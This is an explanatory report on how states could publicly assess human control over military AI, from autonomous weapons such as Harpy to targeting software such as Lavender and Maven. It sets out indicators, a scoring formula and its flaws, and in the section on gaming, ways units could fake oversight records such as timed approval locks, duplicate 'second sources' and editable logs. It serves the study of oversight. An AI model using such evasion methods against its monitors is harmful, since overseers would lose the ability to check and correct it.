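# Annual Public Assessments of Human Control over Military AI

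## Meaningful human control and the idea of a yearly public check

An annual public assessment of human control over military AI would be a yearly public report on whether a country's armed forces kept people in meaningful control of the AI they used in decisions about force. Meaningful human control means that people understand, direct and can stop a system's use of force, and answer for it afterwards. The report would include the standard the forces had to meet, the evidence on whether they met it, and a verdict. As of early December 2026, no country appears to publish one, though several governments publish documents that overlap with it and are easy to mistake for it.

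A hypothetical example shows how policy statements, reports to legislatures, audits and public compliance assessments differ. Suppose a defence ministry has a rule: before a strike on any target proposed by software, an officer must check the target against a second source of intelligence. If the ministry puts the rule on its website, that is a policy statement, and citizens learn what the ministry intends. If the minister sends a parliamentary committee a list of the systems in service, that is a report to a legislature. It covers whatever the law requires, and the committee may be the only reader of the full version. If state auditors spend six months finding out whether the ministry trained its officers in the rule, that is an audit, typically of one programme at one time. In a public compliance assessment, assessors would tell citizens each year how often officers made the second check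 in the past year, how the assessors know, and whether that was good enough. A government can be sincere about its rule and report to parliament on time without knowing whether officers follow the rule during a busy night shift.

### Weapons that select targets, software that recommends them

The assessment would have to cover two sorts of technology. One is the autonomous weapon system, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. Israel's Harpy, a drone with a built-in warhead, is an old and fairly simple example. Its crew launches it towards an area, where it circles and searches for enemy radar. When it detects a signal of the right type, it dives onto the source and explodes without anyone approving the strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the operator of such a weapon may not know exactly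 what it will strike, or when and where. A weapon can work this way with little or no AI. Newer designs search for much more than radar. Human Rights Watch's *UN: Start Talks on Treaty to Ban 'Killer Robots'* (2025) lists camera images and heat shapes among the inputs that software can use to identify a target.

A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions for a person to decide on. The best-known case is Lavender, an Israeli system that the magazine +972 described in April 2024, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender scored residents of Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military disputed this, describing the software as a database for cross-referencing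 intelligence and saying its analysts examined each target independently. In both accounts a person made every decision, but the accounts differ on whether that person exercised real judgment.

An officer can approve software's recommendations without exercising control. Suppose the software recommends 100 targets and 10 of them are wrong. An officer who approves all 100 leaves 10 wrong targets on the list, the same number as if nobody had reviewed it. An officer who rejects ten at random removes, on average, one wrong target and nine right ones, so a tenth of the remaining targets are still wrong. The officer makes a difference only by identifying the wrong targets and rejecting them. That requires time, a source of information other than the software, a rough idea of how the software tends to fail, and enough standing to say no. It also requires resistance to automation bias, the tendency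 to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. An assessor who only counted approvals would find 100 human decisions in the first case but could not tell whether the officer had exercised control.

An assessor can also make the opposite mistake. A Harpy crew approves no individual strike, but if it launches the drone for half an hour over desert that is empty except for one enemy air-defence battery, it has already decided nearly everything that matters. An assessor therefore cannot just check whether a person took the last step, because someone can press the button without exercising control, and the crew may have exercised it earlier by choosing the place, duration and target type.

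### A phrase and its rivals

Article 36, a small British organisation that campaigns on weapons, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. The group is named after the treaty article that obliges states to conduct legal reviews, which check that their forces can use a new weapon lawfully before it is fielded. In a paper on British policy that April, the group pressed the government to explain what its assurances of human control consisted of, and argued for meaningful control over individual attacks. Richard Moyes of Article 36 set out two premises behind the idea in a 2016 paper. The first is that almost nobody accepts a machine applying force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts, with no real awareness of the situation, does not have control in any substantive sense. The word "meaningful"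 therefore indicates that human control must be more than nominal, but it does not specify how much is enough. Moyes offered the term partly to get states to debate that question.

Governments have responded with their own wording. The United States uses "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", from Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapon systems, updated in January 2023. American diplomats have explained in Geneva that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the setting, and that judgment does not require manual control of the weapon. On this reading, a commander may satisfy the policy by deciding once, before launch, where to send a weapon and what it should attack.

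Britain's Ministry of Defence uses the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement" in its 2022 policy paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. People can be involved by supervising the system live or by setting limits on it beforehand. "Involvement" seems the weakest of the nouns in use, since a person can be involved in a process without being able to change it, though how weak it is in practice depends on how the ministry applies "context-appropriate".

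Russia's delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that human control is an important element in complying with the law of armed conflict, but that states should decide its specific forms and methods for themselves, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Mexico, by contrast, has kept the campaigners' phrase "meaningful human control", and its delegate treated predictability, explainability and traceability as its foundation, according to another United Nations transcript.

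The choice between "judgment" and "control" would change an assessor's findings. To assess judgment, they would examine a decision and the thinking of the person who made it, whereas to assess control, they would examine what a person could still do once the machine was running. A force might do well on one and badly on the other at the same time.

### The talks in Geneva

States have tried to agree on a common wording under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties whose protocols restrict weapons including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. They began discussing autonomous weapons there in 2014. The convention works by consensus, so one state can block a proposal that all the others support.

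From 2024 to 2026 a group of governmental experts spent 30 days of formal meetings on a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. The wording on human control softened as the drafts went by. The version of November 2024, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* summarises it, included a prohibition on using autonomous weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". A year later, in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of 18 December 2025, such judgement and control had become something that "is needed" for compliance with international law and that states "should" ensure. ("GGE on LAWS" is the expert group's own abbreviation.) The draft did spell out what states should do about it:

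- keep the weapons under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations;
- limit target types, duration, area and the number of engagements a weapon can undertake by itself;
- prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention;
- make sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can disable or destroy itself;
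- confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

This list is more useful to an assessor than the phrase above it, because several of its items leave evidence. For example, an assessor can check whether anyone set a perimeter and a time limit.

The word "meaningful" had been dropped from the draft text well before the last session. The meeting page of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, UNODA (2026), lists a side event on 1 September with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title. The draft lost other language that week. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had argued in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that the provisions on testing, predictability and reliability were essential to making human control meaningful, and had urged states to keep them. The final report affirms that compliance with international law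 requires human control and judgment. But Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability are gone, and names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weaker language. Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* that the United States wanted flexibility on how people exercise judgment. The loss of traceability affects a public check most directly, because an assessor can do very little if nobody can work out afterwards what a system did and why.

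The group adopted its report by consensus on the night of 4 September. Before the adoption, according to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that the references to control and human judgment create no legal standard beyond existing law and do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Türkiye may have been more open about this reading than most states, and any state that shares it could endorse the report without changing what it does.

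The convention's Seventh Review Conference then met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. About 100 countries wanted binding rules on a short timetable, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reported that the United States had arrived with a proposal for five years of work towards non-binding guidelines. After an all-night session, the delegates settled on two more years of talks. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that the expert group is to use that time to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, and that a binding protocol remains an option. The same article reported that disputes over procedure kept the conference from reviewing how states are carrying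 out the existing convention.

None of the texts so far seems to oblige a state to report publicly on itself. The December 2025 draft came closest. It encouraged states to voluntarily exchange practices on legal reviews, with allowance for security and trade secrets, and it required "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting incidents that might have broken the law of armed conflict. Such reports go from a unit to its superiors and may never reach the public. Even this requirement seems to have made some delegations uneasy. On 3 September the chair announced that he had trimmed a paragraph near the end of the draft to its essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Judging by its position, this was probably the paragraph on incidents.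 Neither the chair's presentation of the adopted report nor Human Rights Watch's account of it mentions any duty to publish or file national reports. The ICRC, which wanted a stronger text, proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, but it did not propose a reporting duty.

Negotiators could still add a yearly check, and they have a precedent in the convention's amended protocol on mines, which already requires its parties to report every year. They would have to want such a check, though, and an instrument from this process is unlikely before late 2028.

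### Choosing the standard

Until then, an assessor can use one of three standards: the state's own policy, the law of armed conflict, or an international text such as the one from Geneva. The assessor has to choose before gathering evidence, because the same event can meet one standard and fail another.

Suppose a navy launches a radar-hunting drone for two hours over a stretch of coast that includes a civilian port. The navy has no means of recalling the drone, which destroys one military radar and harms nobody else. Under a national policy modelled on the American phrase, the assessor would ask whether the commander exercised appropriate judgment before the launch and whether the weapon had gone through the required approvals. The answer to both may well be yes. Under the law of armed conflict, the assessor would ask whether the attack distinguished military from civilian objects, whether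 the expected civilian harm was excessive, and whether the commander took feasible precautions. The assessor would need to find out what the commander knew about the port, because the lack of civilian harm might have been luck. Under the list in the December 2025 draft, the assessor would also look for a way to deactivate the drone in time. Without a recall link or a self-destruct or self-deactivation mechanism, the navy would fail on that point even though the mission went well.

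Each possible standard has a weakness. A state assessed against its own policy can write a lenient one and pass every year. The law of armed conflict applies whatever a ministry prefers, but it has no express rule about human control. An assessor would have to infer how much control the duties on distinction and precaution imply, and lawyers disagree about that. The Geneva text would allow comparison between countries, but it is not binding and covers only part of the subject. The December draft defined its subject as weapons that identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human operator". That definition excludes software like Lavender, which produces names for an officer to approve. An assessment that used it would therefore miss the systems where the main worry is that officers approve targets without real scrutiny.

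Even for weapons, the definition needs care in borderline cases. In the United Nations transcript, the chair explained that the adopted version depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. He also distinguished a particular group of targets chosen by the attackers, such as one enemy formation, from a general class within which the system chooses its own targets. The definition still covers a weapon that chooses within a general class. An assessor counting a country's autonomous weapons would have to apply that distinction to each system, and two honest assessors could reach different totals.

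The state's own policy is probably the best standard to start with. It is usually the most specific of the three, and a government cannot easily disown a rule that it wrote. But the assessor would have to print the rule beside the verdict, so that readers can see when a force has met a lenient one. The assessor would also have to treat the law of armed conflict as the minimum standard.

### Whether a yearly check is worth having

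The case for a yearly public check begins with how little outsiders can see. Militaries are building more autonomy into their weapons, but public information does not always establish how far people were involved in a given attack, as Anews notes. Governments ask citizens to trust that a human remains in charge, but each government defines those words for itself, and no international body has the job of checking. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots argues that accountability is only possible where people have meaningful control, and that control depends on users having a working understanding of the system. If so, losing control also means that no one can be held accountable for mistakes, and the public has an interest in learning of that loss before a disaster. A single audit would miss later changes in the systems and in how people use them, which is the reason to repeat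 it every year. A weapon that passed its legal review in March may be running different target-recognition software by October, and officers who checked every recommendation in the first month may be approving them without checking by the tenth.

One objection to a yearly public check is that it could infringe on sovereignty. Russia wants each state to choose its own forms of control, and Türkiye insisted that nothing in the Geneva report requires anyone to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. These are objections to outside demands, so a country that decided to assess itself would avoid most of them. It would still face the worry that publication helps an enemy, and because its rivals do not publish such assessments, only its own failures would appear in the newspapers. People who favour strict control object for a different reason. If a ministry chooses the standard,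 collects the evidence and writes the verdict, the yearly report may reassure the public without informing it, and officers may learn to produce whatever the ministry counts, such as a second signature or a minimum number of seconds on the screen. This objection is more serious because a bad measure would make even a fully declassified report misleading, while secrecy only limits what an assessor may publish. Its strength depends on whether control leaves signs that an outsider can observe and a busy unit cannot easily fake.

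## Turning human control into measurable indicators

Assessors can't measure human control directly, so they have to break it into parts and look for a record of each one, such as an order that set a time limit or a log entry that shows an officer opening a second source of intelligence. An indicator is an observable fact that serves as a sign of control. Philosophers, lawyers and military engineers have been breaking control into parts for about ten years, mostly to help diplomats negotiate or engineers design systems, and their lists of parts overlap a good deal.

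### The parts of control

In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), Heather Roff and Richard Moyes start from the two premises described earlier and list four elements of meaningful human control. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user should have accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the place where it will operate. A person should act while that information is still relevant, and there should be a way to intervene afterwards. Identifiable people should be accountable for the result. Roff and Moyes spread these elements across the periods before, during and after an attack, because a failure in one period carries over into the next. For example, if nobody tested a weapon in fog, its commander cannot predict what it will do in fog.

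They also require a person to exercise legal judgment over each attack, at the level of the fighting unit. They hold that a general who approves a campaign has not controlled the attacks within it, and that a weapon may not move from one attack to the next without a human order. But they concede that nobody has defined in practical terms where one attack ends and another begins. Suppose a force sends out drones on a single order to hunt vehicles for three days, and the drones hit 60. A human approved 100% of the attacks if the whole operation counts as one attack, but individually approved none of them if each strike counts separately. An assessor who publishes either figure has to publish the counting rule with it.

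In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for human control, which *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) summarises as tracking and tracing. Tracking means that a system responds to the relevant human reasons. Tracing means that its outcomes lead back to a person who understood what it could do. Suppose aid workers open a clinic in an empty school, and at nine in the morning the force adds the building to its no-strike list. If the targeting software still recommends the school at noon, it is not tracking a reason its users hold, even if officers are watching the screen. An assessor can check this by comparing the software's output before and after the change. For tracing, the assessor needs a name and some evidence that the named person was competent, so a signature from an officer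 who never trained on the system is not enough.

Other work concentrates on limits that people set in advance. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, propose three kinds of measure to compensate for the user's uncertainty about what an autonomous weapon will strike, when and where:

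- limits on the weapon itself, covering target types, task, area, duration and effects, along with ways to deactivate it;
- control of the surroundings, for instance by using the weapon only where there are no civilians or by keeping civilians out;
- supervision by a person who can intervene where necessary.

An assessor can check many of these measures against orders and logs, as with the list in the December 2025 draft. Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) turns similar limits into questions for officials who review new weapons, and notes that the answers affect one another. A weapon with a broad target profile (the sensor data it treats as a sign of a target) may need to be restricted to a smaller area and a shorter running time than one with a narrow profile. An assessor who judged each limit separately could pass a dangerous combination of limits or fail a safe one.

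The most recent large study is *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, which NATO's Science and Technology Organization (STO) released in January 2026. It classifies control by when people exercise it (in real time or beforehand), by whether one person or several do so, and by whether it is direct or indirect. According to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*, the research group concluded that control belongs to the whole arrangement of people, machines and organisations, and offered 17 possible ways to secure it. Nordic Defence Sector reports that these methods range from design guidelines to measures of situational awareness, and that the group found no universal solution. A force could adopt many of them without learning whether its officers had control on a given day.

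An assessor can do more with the example requirements that the same group drafted for engineers. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish, reproduces these requirements, which follow six dimensions of control from earlier NATO work: freedom to choose among courses of action, the ability to change the system's behaviour, time to decide, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and the ability to predict what it will do. One requires a system to provide "sufficient time" for a trained person to understand the situation, predict the system's behaviour, decide and act. The group put "sufficient time" in square brackets so that each project would replace it with a figure and a test. The requirement commits nobody to anything until a project fills in the figure, at which point it is nearly an indicator. The NATO STO summary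 of the symposium where Boardman and McNeish presented their paper still listed robust evaluation metrics as work to be done.

Nearly everything on these lists concerns what people are able to do. That covers much of the problem for a weapon that runs by itself, but not for decision-support software, because an officer who must approve each target can always formally refuse. According to Firlej and Taeihagh's *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020), the United States told the Geneva talks that reflexive approval of recommended strikes involves "little, if any, judgment". Such software is already in heavy use. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (War on the Rocks, 2026) describes how the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir and running Anthropic's Claude, helped generate and prioritise targets in this year's war between the United States and Iran. An assessor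 of a system like Maven needs proof that officers could refuse targets and indicators of how they used that power.

### Ten indicators

The table below combines the theorists' lists with questions about how people actually exercise judgment. Most rows depend on the engagement record. For each use of force, this record stores what the system showed, what the person did, when they did it, and on whose authority.

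| Indicator | Question | Record that answers it | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target limits | Did a person decide what the system could attack or recommend? | Target profile in use; tests of what else fits it | No written profile, or one that common civilian objects also fit |
| Area and duration | Did a person set limits that suited what they knew about the place? | Mission order; position and time logs; date of the intelligence | No limits, limits exceeded, or intelligence too old for the order |
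| Understanding | Could the users predict how the system behaves and fails? | Users' test results on the current software version | No test, a failed test, or a test on an older version |
| Response to reasons | When people changed an instruction, did the system's behaviour change? | Time of each change, such as a no-strike entry; later output | Attacks or recommendations that ignore the change |
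| Time to decide | Did each person have time for the required checks? | Times of display and decision; cases per person per shift | Less time than trained people need in trials |
| Independent information | Did the person consult a source other than the software? | Log of sources opened; origin of their data | No second source, or one that draws on the same data |
| Use of judgment | Did people reject wrong recommendations more often than right ones? | Decisions and reasons; later findings about the targets | Similar rejection rates for wrong and right recommendations |
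| Ability to stop | Could a person halt the system or cancel the strike before harm? | Abort tests; log of the communications link; attempted aborts | No timely abort, and no earlier limits tight enough to replace it |
| Responsibility | Who authorised this use, and could that person have refused? | Named authorisation; written powers; past refusals | No name, or a name without the power to refuse |
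| Traceability | Can someone outside the unit reconstruct what happened? | Engagement record with a copy held outside the unit | Missing, altered or unreadable records |

The table leaves out numbers because a force would have to supply them for each type of system and mission. Some rows also mean different things for weapons and software. For a radar-hunting drone, "time to decide" is the period before launch when the commander is studying the area, while for software like Lavender, it is the time an officer has for each name.

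The row on understanding includes the software version because an officer's test result should expire when the software changes. Article 36 similarly argued for a new legal review after such changes.

The row on the use of judgment is the hardest to fill in and probably the most informative for decision-support systems. Suppose two units each receive 1,000 target recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and each unit rejects 100. Officers in the first unit reject 60 wrong ones and 40 right ones, so 40 of the 900 they approve are wrong, or 4.4%. Officers in the second reject 10 wrong ones and 90 right ones, so 90 of the 900 they approve are wrong, or 10%, which is no better than rejecting at random. A ministry that published only the rejection rate would report 10% for both units. To tell them apart, an assessor has to know which recommendations were wrong, either by investigating a sample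 of real engagements afterwards or by testing officers on cases with known answers.

An assessment can easily reduce traceability to a yes-or-no question. *Towards a Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023) collects accountability measures for AI in general, most of which check whether an organisation has a process in place. Such checks are easy to run and reveal gaps quickly. But a force can truthfully answer that it keeps logs even if they record only the time of an approval and not what was on the officer's screen. A better test would be whether an outsider can explain what happened in one engagement from its record.

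### One score from five dimensions

Ten answers per system are a lot for a newspaper reader, and a ministry would be tempted to combine them into one number. Nayak and colleagues have worked out how that might be done for autonomous cyber weapons, by which they mean state-run systems that choose their own targets and actions without a person approving each engagement. They score a weapon from 0 to 1 on five dimensions, multiply each score by a weight and add the results:

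**score = 0.25 × understand + 0.25 × predict + 0.30 × override + 0.10 × time + 0.10 × audit**

They define the ends of each scale:

- *Understand* is 0 if nobody documented the system's behaviour before deployment, and 1 if someone characterised it across all the conditions of use.
- *Predict* is 0 if the people who authorise the system cannot see how it selects targets, and 1 if they could list the possible targets in advance.
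- *Override* is 0 if there is no way to abort, and 1 if a designated operator can abort at any moment.
- *Time* depends on the interval between the moment the operators can see an action and the moment it becomes irreversible. It is 0 if the two coincide, and 1 if hours or more separate them.
- *Audit* is 0 if no log of individual actions survives, and 1 if a body outside the unit can review a full log.

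Override has the largest weight because the European Union's AI Act and ICRC guidance both stress the ability to stop a system in real time. Nayak and colleagues call the weights illustrative. They designed a panel of 8 to 15 experts to set new ones but have not convened it.

A system that scores zero on time and perfectly on everything else gets a total of 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.30 + 0 + 0.10 = 0.90. Its abort command works, so the operator can stop the system before its next action. But every action is irreversible by the time the operator sees it, so nobody can prevent an action the system has already begun. With these weights, a complete failure on time lowers the total by 0.10, the same as a complete failure on audit.

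Whether 0.90 is good enough depends on the pass mark, which Nayak and colleagues derive from two quantities. One is *R*, the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to civilian harm, which they set at 15. The other is *π*, the probability that the target most likely to be civilian really is civilian. They imagine a borderline system that scores 1 − 1/*R*, or about 0.93, on override and *π* on everything else, and use its total as the pass mark:

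**pass mark = 0.70 × π + 0.30 × (1 − 1/R)**

If *π* is 0.85, the pass mark is 0.595 + 0.28 = 0.875, and the system that leaves no time to intervene passes. If the targets are wholly civilian, *π* is 1, so the pass mark rises to 0.98 and the system fails.

Nayak and colleagues address this problem in a footnote. Their example is a system that is perfect except for 0.60 on override, which totals 0.88 and would also pass. They therefore add a second check, which requires a system to match the borderline system on every dimension. With *π* at 0.85, a system needs at least 0.85 on time, so the system with zero fails. But they omit this check from the treaty clause they propose. Under that clause, a state is responsible for harm its autonomous cyber system causes within the limits of its authorisation, unless the state shows that the system's total exceeded the pass mark and that the harm came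 from an action outside the system's programmed parameters. The 0.90 system meets the first condition. Diplomats who copied the clause without the footnote would therefore adopt a test that ignores failure on a single dimension if the total is high enough.

The pass mark has other weaknesses. It is hard to see why the ratio between military advantage and expected civilian harm should determine how good an abort command must be, even though the law requires attackers to weigh the two. No court has adopted the figure of 15. A system with a perfect score of 1.00 would also exceed the 0.98 pass mark for purely civilian targets, although attacking them is unlawful however well people control the weapon. Nayak and colleagues say that reaching the pass mark does not certify compliance, and an assessor would need to repeat that beside every score.

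Requiring a minimum score on every dimension measures control better than a total does, because a person with no time to act gains little from understanding the system perfectly. At a pass mark of 0.875, the 0.90 system would pass, while a system that scores 0.85 on all five dimensions would fail. Requiring at least 0.80 on every dimension would reverse these results, and most people would probably prefer their own side to use the second system.

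With minimums, though, one mistaken score is enough to fail a sound system. Suppose assessors have a 5% chance of wrongly failing a sound system on any one minimum, and that these errors are independent. The chance of at least one wrongful failure is then about 23% for five dimensions (1 − 0.95⁵) and about 40% for ten indicators. Assessors who use minimums should therefore recheck each failure before publishing it.

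A zero on *time* may not be a failure of control. A perfect score on *predict* means that someone could have listed every possible target beforehand. A captain who switches on a ship's automatic gun over an empty sea, and restricts it to objects approaching fast, is in much the same position as the Harpy crew over the empty desert, and a few more seconds would add little. The table's row on stopping allows for this by accepting tight earlier limits in place of a timely abort. Nayak and colleagues recognise that defensive systems are a difficult case because their value lies in acting faster than people can, and they leave open whether such systems need a separate threshold. A reader who sees a total of 0.90 can't tell whether the missing tenth reflects a sensible ship's defence or an attack weapon that acted too fast for its operators to control. Publishing the five scores separately would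 at least show where the points were lost.

A larger gap in the formula is that none of its five dimensions measures whether people used the control they had. Decision-support software illustrates this, although Nayak and colleagues exclude any system in which a human authorises each action. Suppose an assessor scored a target-recommendation tool. Engineers have documented how it behaves, the whole target list is visible in advance, officers can reject any name, several hours pass before each strike, and an outside body can inspect the logs. The tool would score 1.00 whether the officers investigated every name or approved the whole list unread.

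Two assessors might also give the same case different scores. Nayak and colleagues scored eleven real operations between 0.19 and 0.66, and an imaginary, well-governed defensive system at 0.91. They then had three instances of a large language model score the same twelve cases independently. The three agreed closely with one another and put all eleven operations far below the pass mark, but they gave the imaginary system only 0.80 to 0.82, which changed its result from a pass to a fail. Agreement between copies of one model is also weak evidence that human assessors would agree. The method seems reliable for identifying very poor control but not for judging systems near the pass mark, where many would score if armed forces designed them to pass.

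Missing information also affects the scores, because Nayak and colleagues give the lowest score on any dimension that public reports don't cover. These low scores make failure more likely, so they bias the results towards the finding that every operation failed, although Nayak and colleagues describe the bias as working against that finding. For a secret programme, a low score might reflect poor control or just good secrecy. An annual assessment should have a separate category for "no evidence" and show how many years in a row each system has been in it.

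### Whether control depends too much on context

Many officers would object, with considerable support in the literature, that control depends on context and cannot be quantified. Roff and Moyes write that "timely" intervention could mean anything from picoseconds to days. Thirty seconds may be plenty to confirm that a radar signal comes from a warship alone at sea, but far too little to identify a man in a crowded apartment building. Boardman and McNeish point out that live supervision may be impossible when an enemy jams communications, a missile arrives too fast, or one person has too many systems to watch. A universal minimum of two minutes per decision, for example, would be unworkable for the missile and dangerously short for the apartment building.

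The right number varies in the example, but in both cases the assessor can ask whether the person had time for the necessary checks. A force can work out how long those checks take for each class of mission before the mission starts. It might run trials and find that a trained officer needs eight minutes to complete the required checks on a building in a town. The assessor can then compare the records for that class of mission with the eight-minute figure. Boulanin and colleagues note that some measures of control probably apply in all circumstances, while others depend on context. Responsibility and traceability seem to belong in the first group, since it should be possible to find out afterwards who authorised almost any mission.

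*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an "advance control directive" for systems that act too fast for live supervision, modelled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they want if they can no longer decide. Commanders would rehearse the system's decisions in a slowed-down simulation, work through the risks with experts, and authorise a set of future actions before deployment. Devitt leaves open the specific legal requirements and whether autonomous systems are predictable enough for this to work. An assessor could check a signed, dated directive with stated limits much more easily than a claim that control was "appropriate in the circumstances". Under Roff and Moyes's requirement of judgment over each attack, a local commander would still have to decide that the directive suited the attack at hand.

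The objection does rule out some uses of the indicators. Averaging decision times across ship defences and strikes on houses would be meaningless, and ranking countries by total score would be little better. A force that chooses its own figures can also choose easy ones. Roff and Moyes regard the thresholds as political choices, so somebody outside the force ought to examine why it chose eight minutes rather than twelve. A figure can also become wrong within hours if refugees move into the area. Boardman and McNeish consider rapid reassessment during an operation necessary but challenging. An assessor could at least check whether anyone reconsidered the limits after the situation changed.

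### Gaming the indicators

For most rows of the table, officers could learn to produce whatever a ministry counts. Software can lock the approval button for 60 seconds while the officer looks at something else. The "second source" can be another display of the same intercepted phone call. A unit can let obviously bad recommendations through to its officers so that they have something to reject. A commander can describe three days of strikes as a single attack and approve it once. Boardman and McNeish describe a related worry in the Geneva talks about "nominal human control", where a system's designers include a person mainly to satisfy policy or take the blame.

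Figures can also mislead when they are reported honestly. *Human vs. Machine* (2026), a Cipher Brief opinion article based on the war in Ukraine, describes safeguards that exist in name only once there are more targets than any operator can review. Approvals look the same in the records before and after this happens, which is a reason to publish the number of cases per officer alongside them.

Some indicators are easier for a unit to fake than others. Even a unit that cares only about its score will find it easiest to maintain a working abort link if the test is unannounced, and to keep proper records if inspectors check copies stored outside the unit. Signatures and time spent on a screen are much easier to fake, so an assessor should give them little weight unless other evidence supports them.

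Some of that evidence comes from simple arithmetic. Suppose a unit reports that one officer reviewed 200 recommendations in an eight-hour shift and spent five minutes on each. That is 1,000 minutes of work in a 480-minute shift, so either other people did some of the reviewing, the officer had several cases open at once, or the times are wrong. The spread of review times can also be useful evidence. If the approval button stays locked for a minimum of 60 seconds and 70% of approvals come between 60 and 65 seconds, officers are probably waiting for it to unlock. A ministry that published only the share of decisions above the minimum would report 100%, so the assessor should publish the distribution of review times.

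The best protection against gaming is to measure whether people catch mistakes, because waiting 60 seconds or adding a signature does not improve that result. A force can publish the standard in full but keep secret which cases the assessor will examine, much as a tax office publishes the rules but not the list of people it plans to audit. Officers may still recognise a planted error if it looks unlike the software's real ones, and they may be more careful when they suspect a test. A unit that can edit its own logs can defeat nearly all of these checks, so the assessor needs a copy of the records that the unit cannot alter.

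## Evidence from laws, approvals and legal reviews

Armed forces produce many documents about a weapon before anyone uses it, such as an approval to develop it, a lawyer's opinion, an approval to field it and perhaps a notice to legislators. These are the easiest evidence for an assessor to gather. They are dated and signed, and several offices usually keep copies, so a unit cannot secretly rewrite them after something goes wrong. The American documents are a good starting point because the Pentagon publishes its approval rules and Congress requires a yearly report on some of the results.

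### Two approvals before fielding

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon system before formal development and again before fielding, unless an exemption applies. Since September 2025 the department has also used the name Department of War, so some recent documents refer to a Secretary of War. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering for development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for fielding. Each time, the officials must verify seven points, which the table groups by subject.

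| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment | Demonstrations show that equipment, doctrine and training let them do so |
| Time and area | The weapon will stay within the limits its users intend, or else stop or ask for input | No separate point |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and planned use account for it | No separate point |
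| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safeguards exist, along with monitoring of changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist | Tests have covered realistic conditions, and engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Training and controls | No separate point | Users have adequate training and readily understandable controls |
| AI ethics principles | Plans exist | Use will be consistent with them |
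| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A legal review is complete |

The fielding approval is much better evidence, because people have operated the weapon in tests by then, whereas officials are largely reading plans before development. But the directive doesn't quantify its main requirement, "appropriate levels of human judgment", at either stage. It is similarly open about failures, since minimising them means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. An approval therefore shows that three officials were satisfied, but to learn why, an assessor would need the file behind it, with the test results, the time operators had and the errors the officials were willing to accept.

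Approvals don't expire, either. A modified weapon needs a new review only if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved. Suppose engineers update the target-recognition software every month and no single update seems substantial. After a year the weapon may recognise targets quite differently. Under the directive, the comparison is with the approved version, so an assessor should ask how much the software in service differs from that version rather than from last month's.

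### Weapons that need no senior approval

The exemptions are broad. These weapons can go through the ordinary procurement process without the three officials:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected;
- weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and they attack only objects;
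- weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels, on the same two conditions;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects.

Cyber capabilities, mines and unarmed platforms are outside the directive altogether.

If the Pentagon bought a drone like the Harpy, it would need both approvals, because "enemy radars" is a class of targets rather than a specific group. A ship's automatic gun would usually be exempt. Targeting software such as Maven would probably not need the senior review, however the department classified it. If the software counts as part of a weapon system, the weapon is semi-autonomous and exempt, because the software finds and ranks targets but an operator decides. If it doesn't count as part of a weapon system, the directive doesn't apply.

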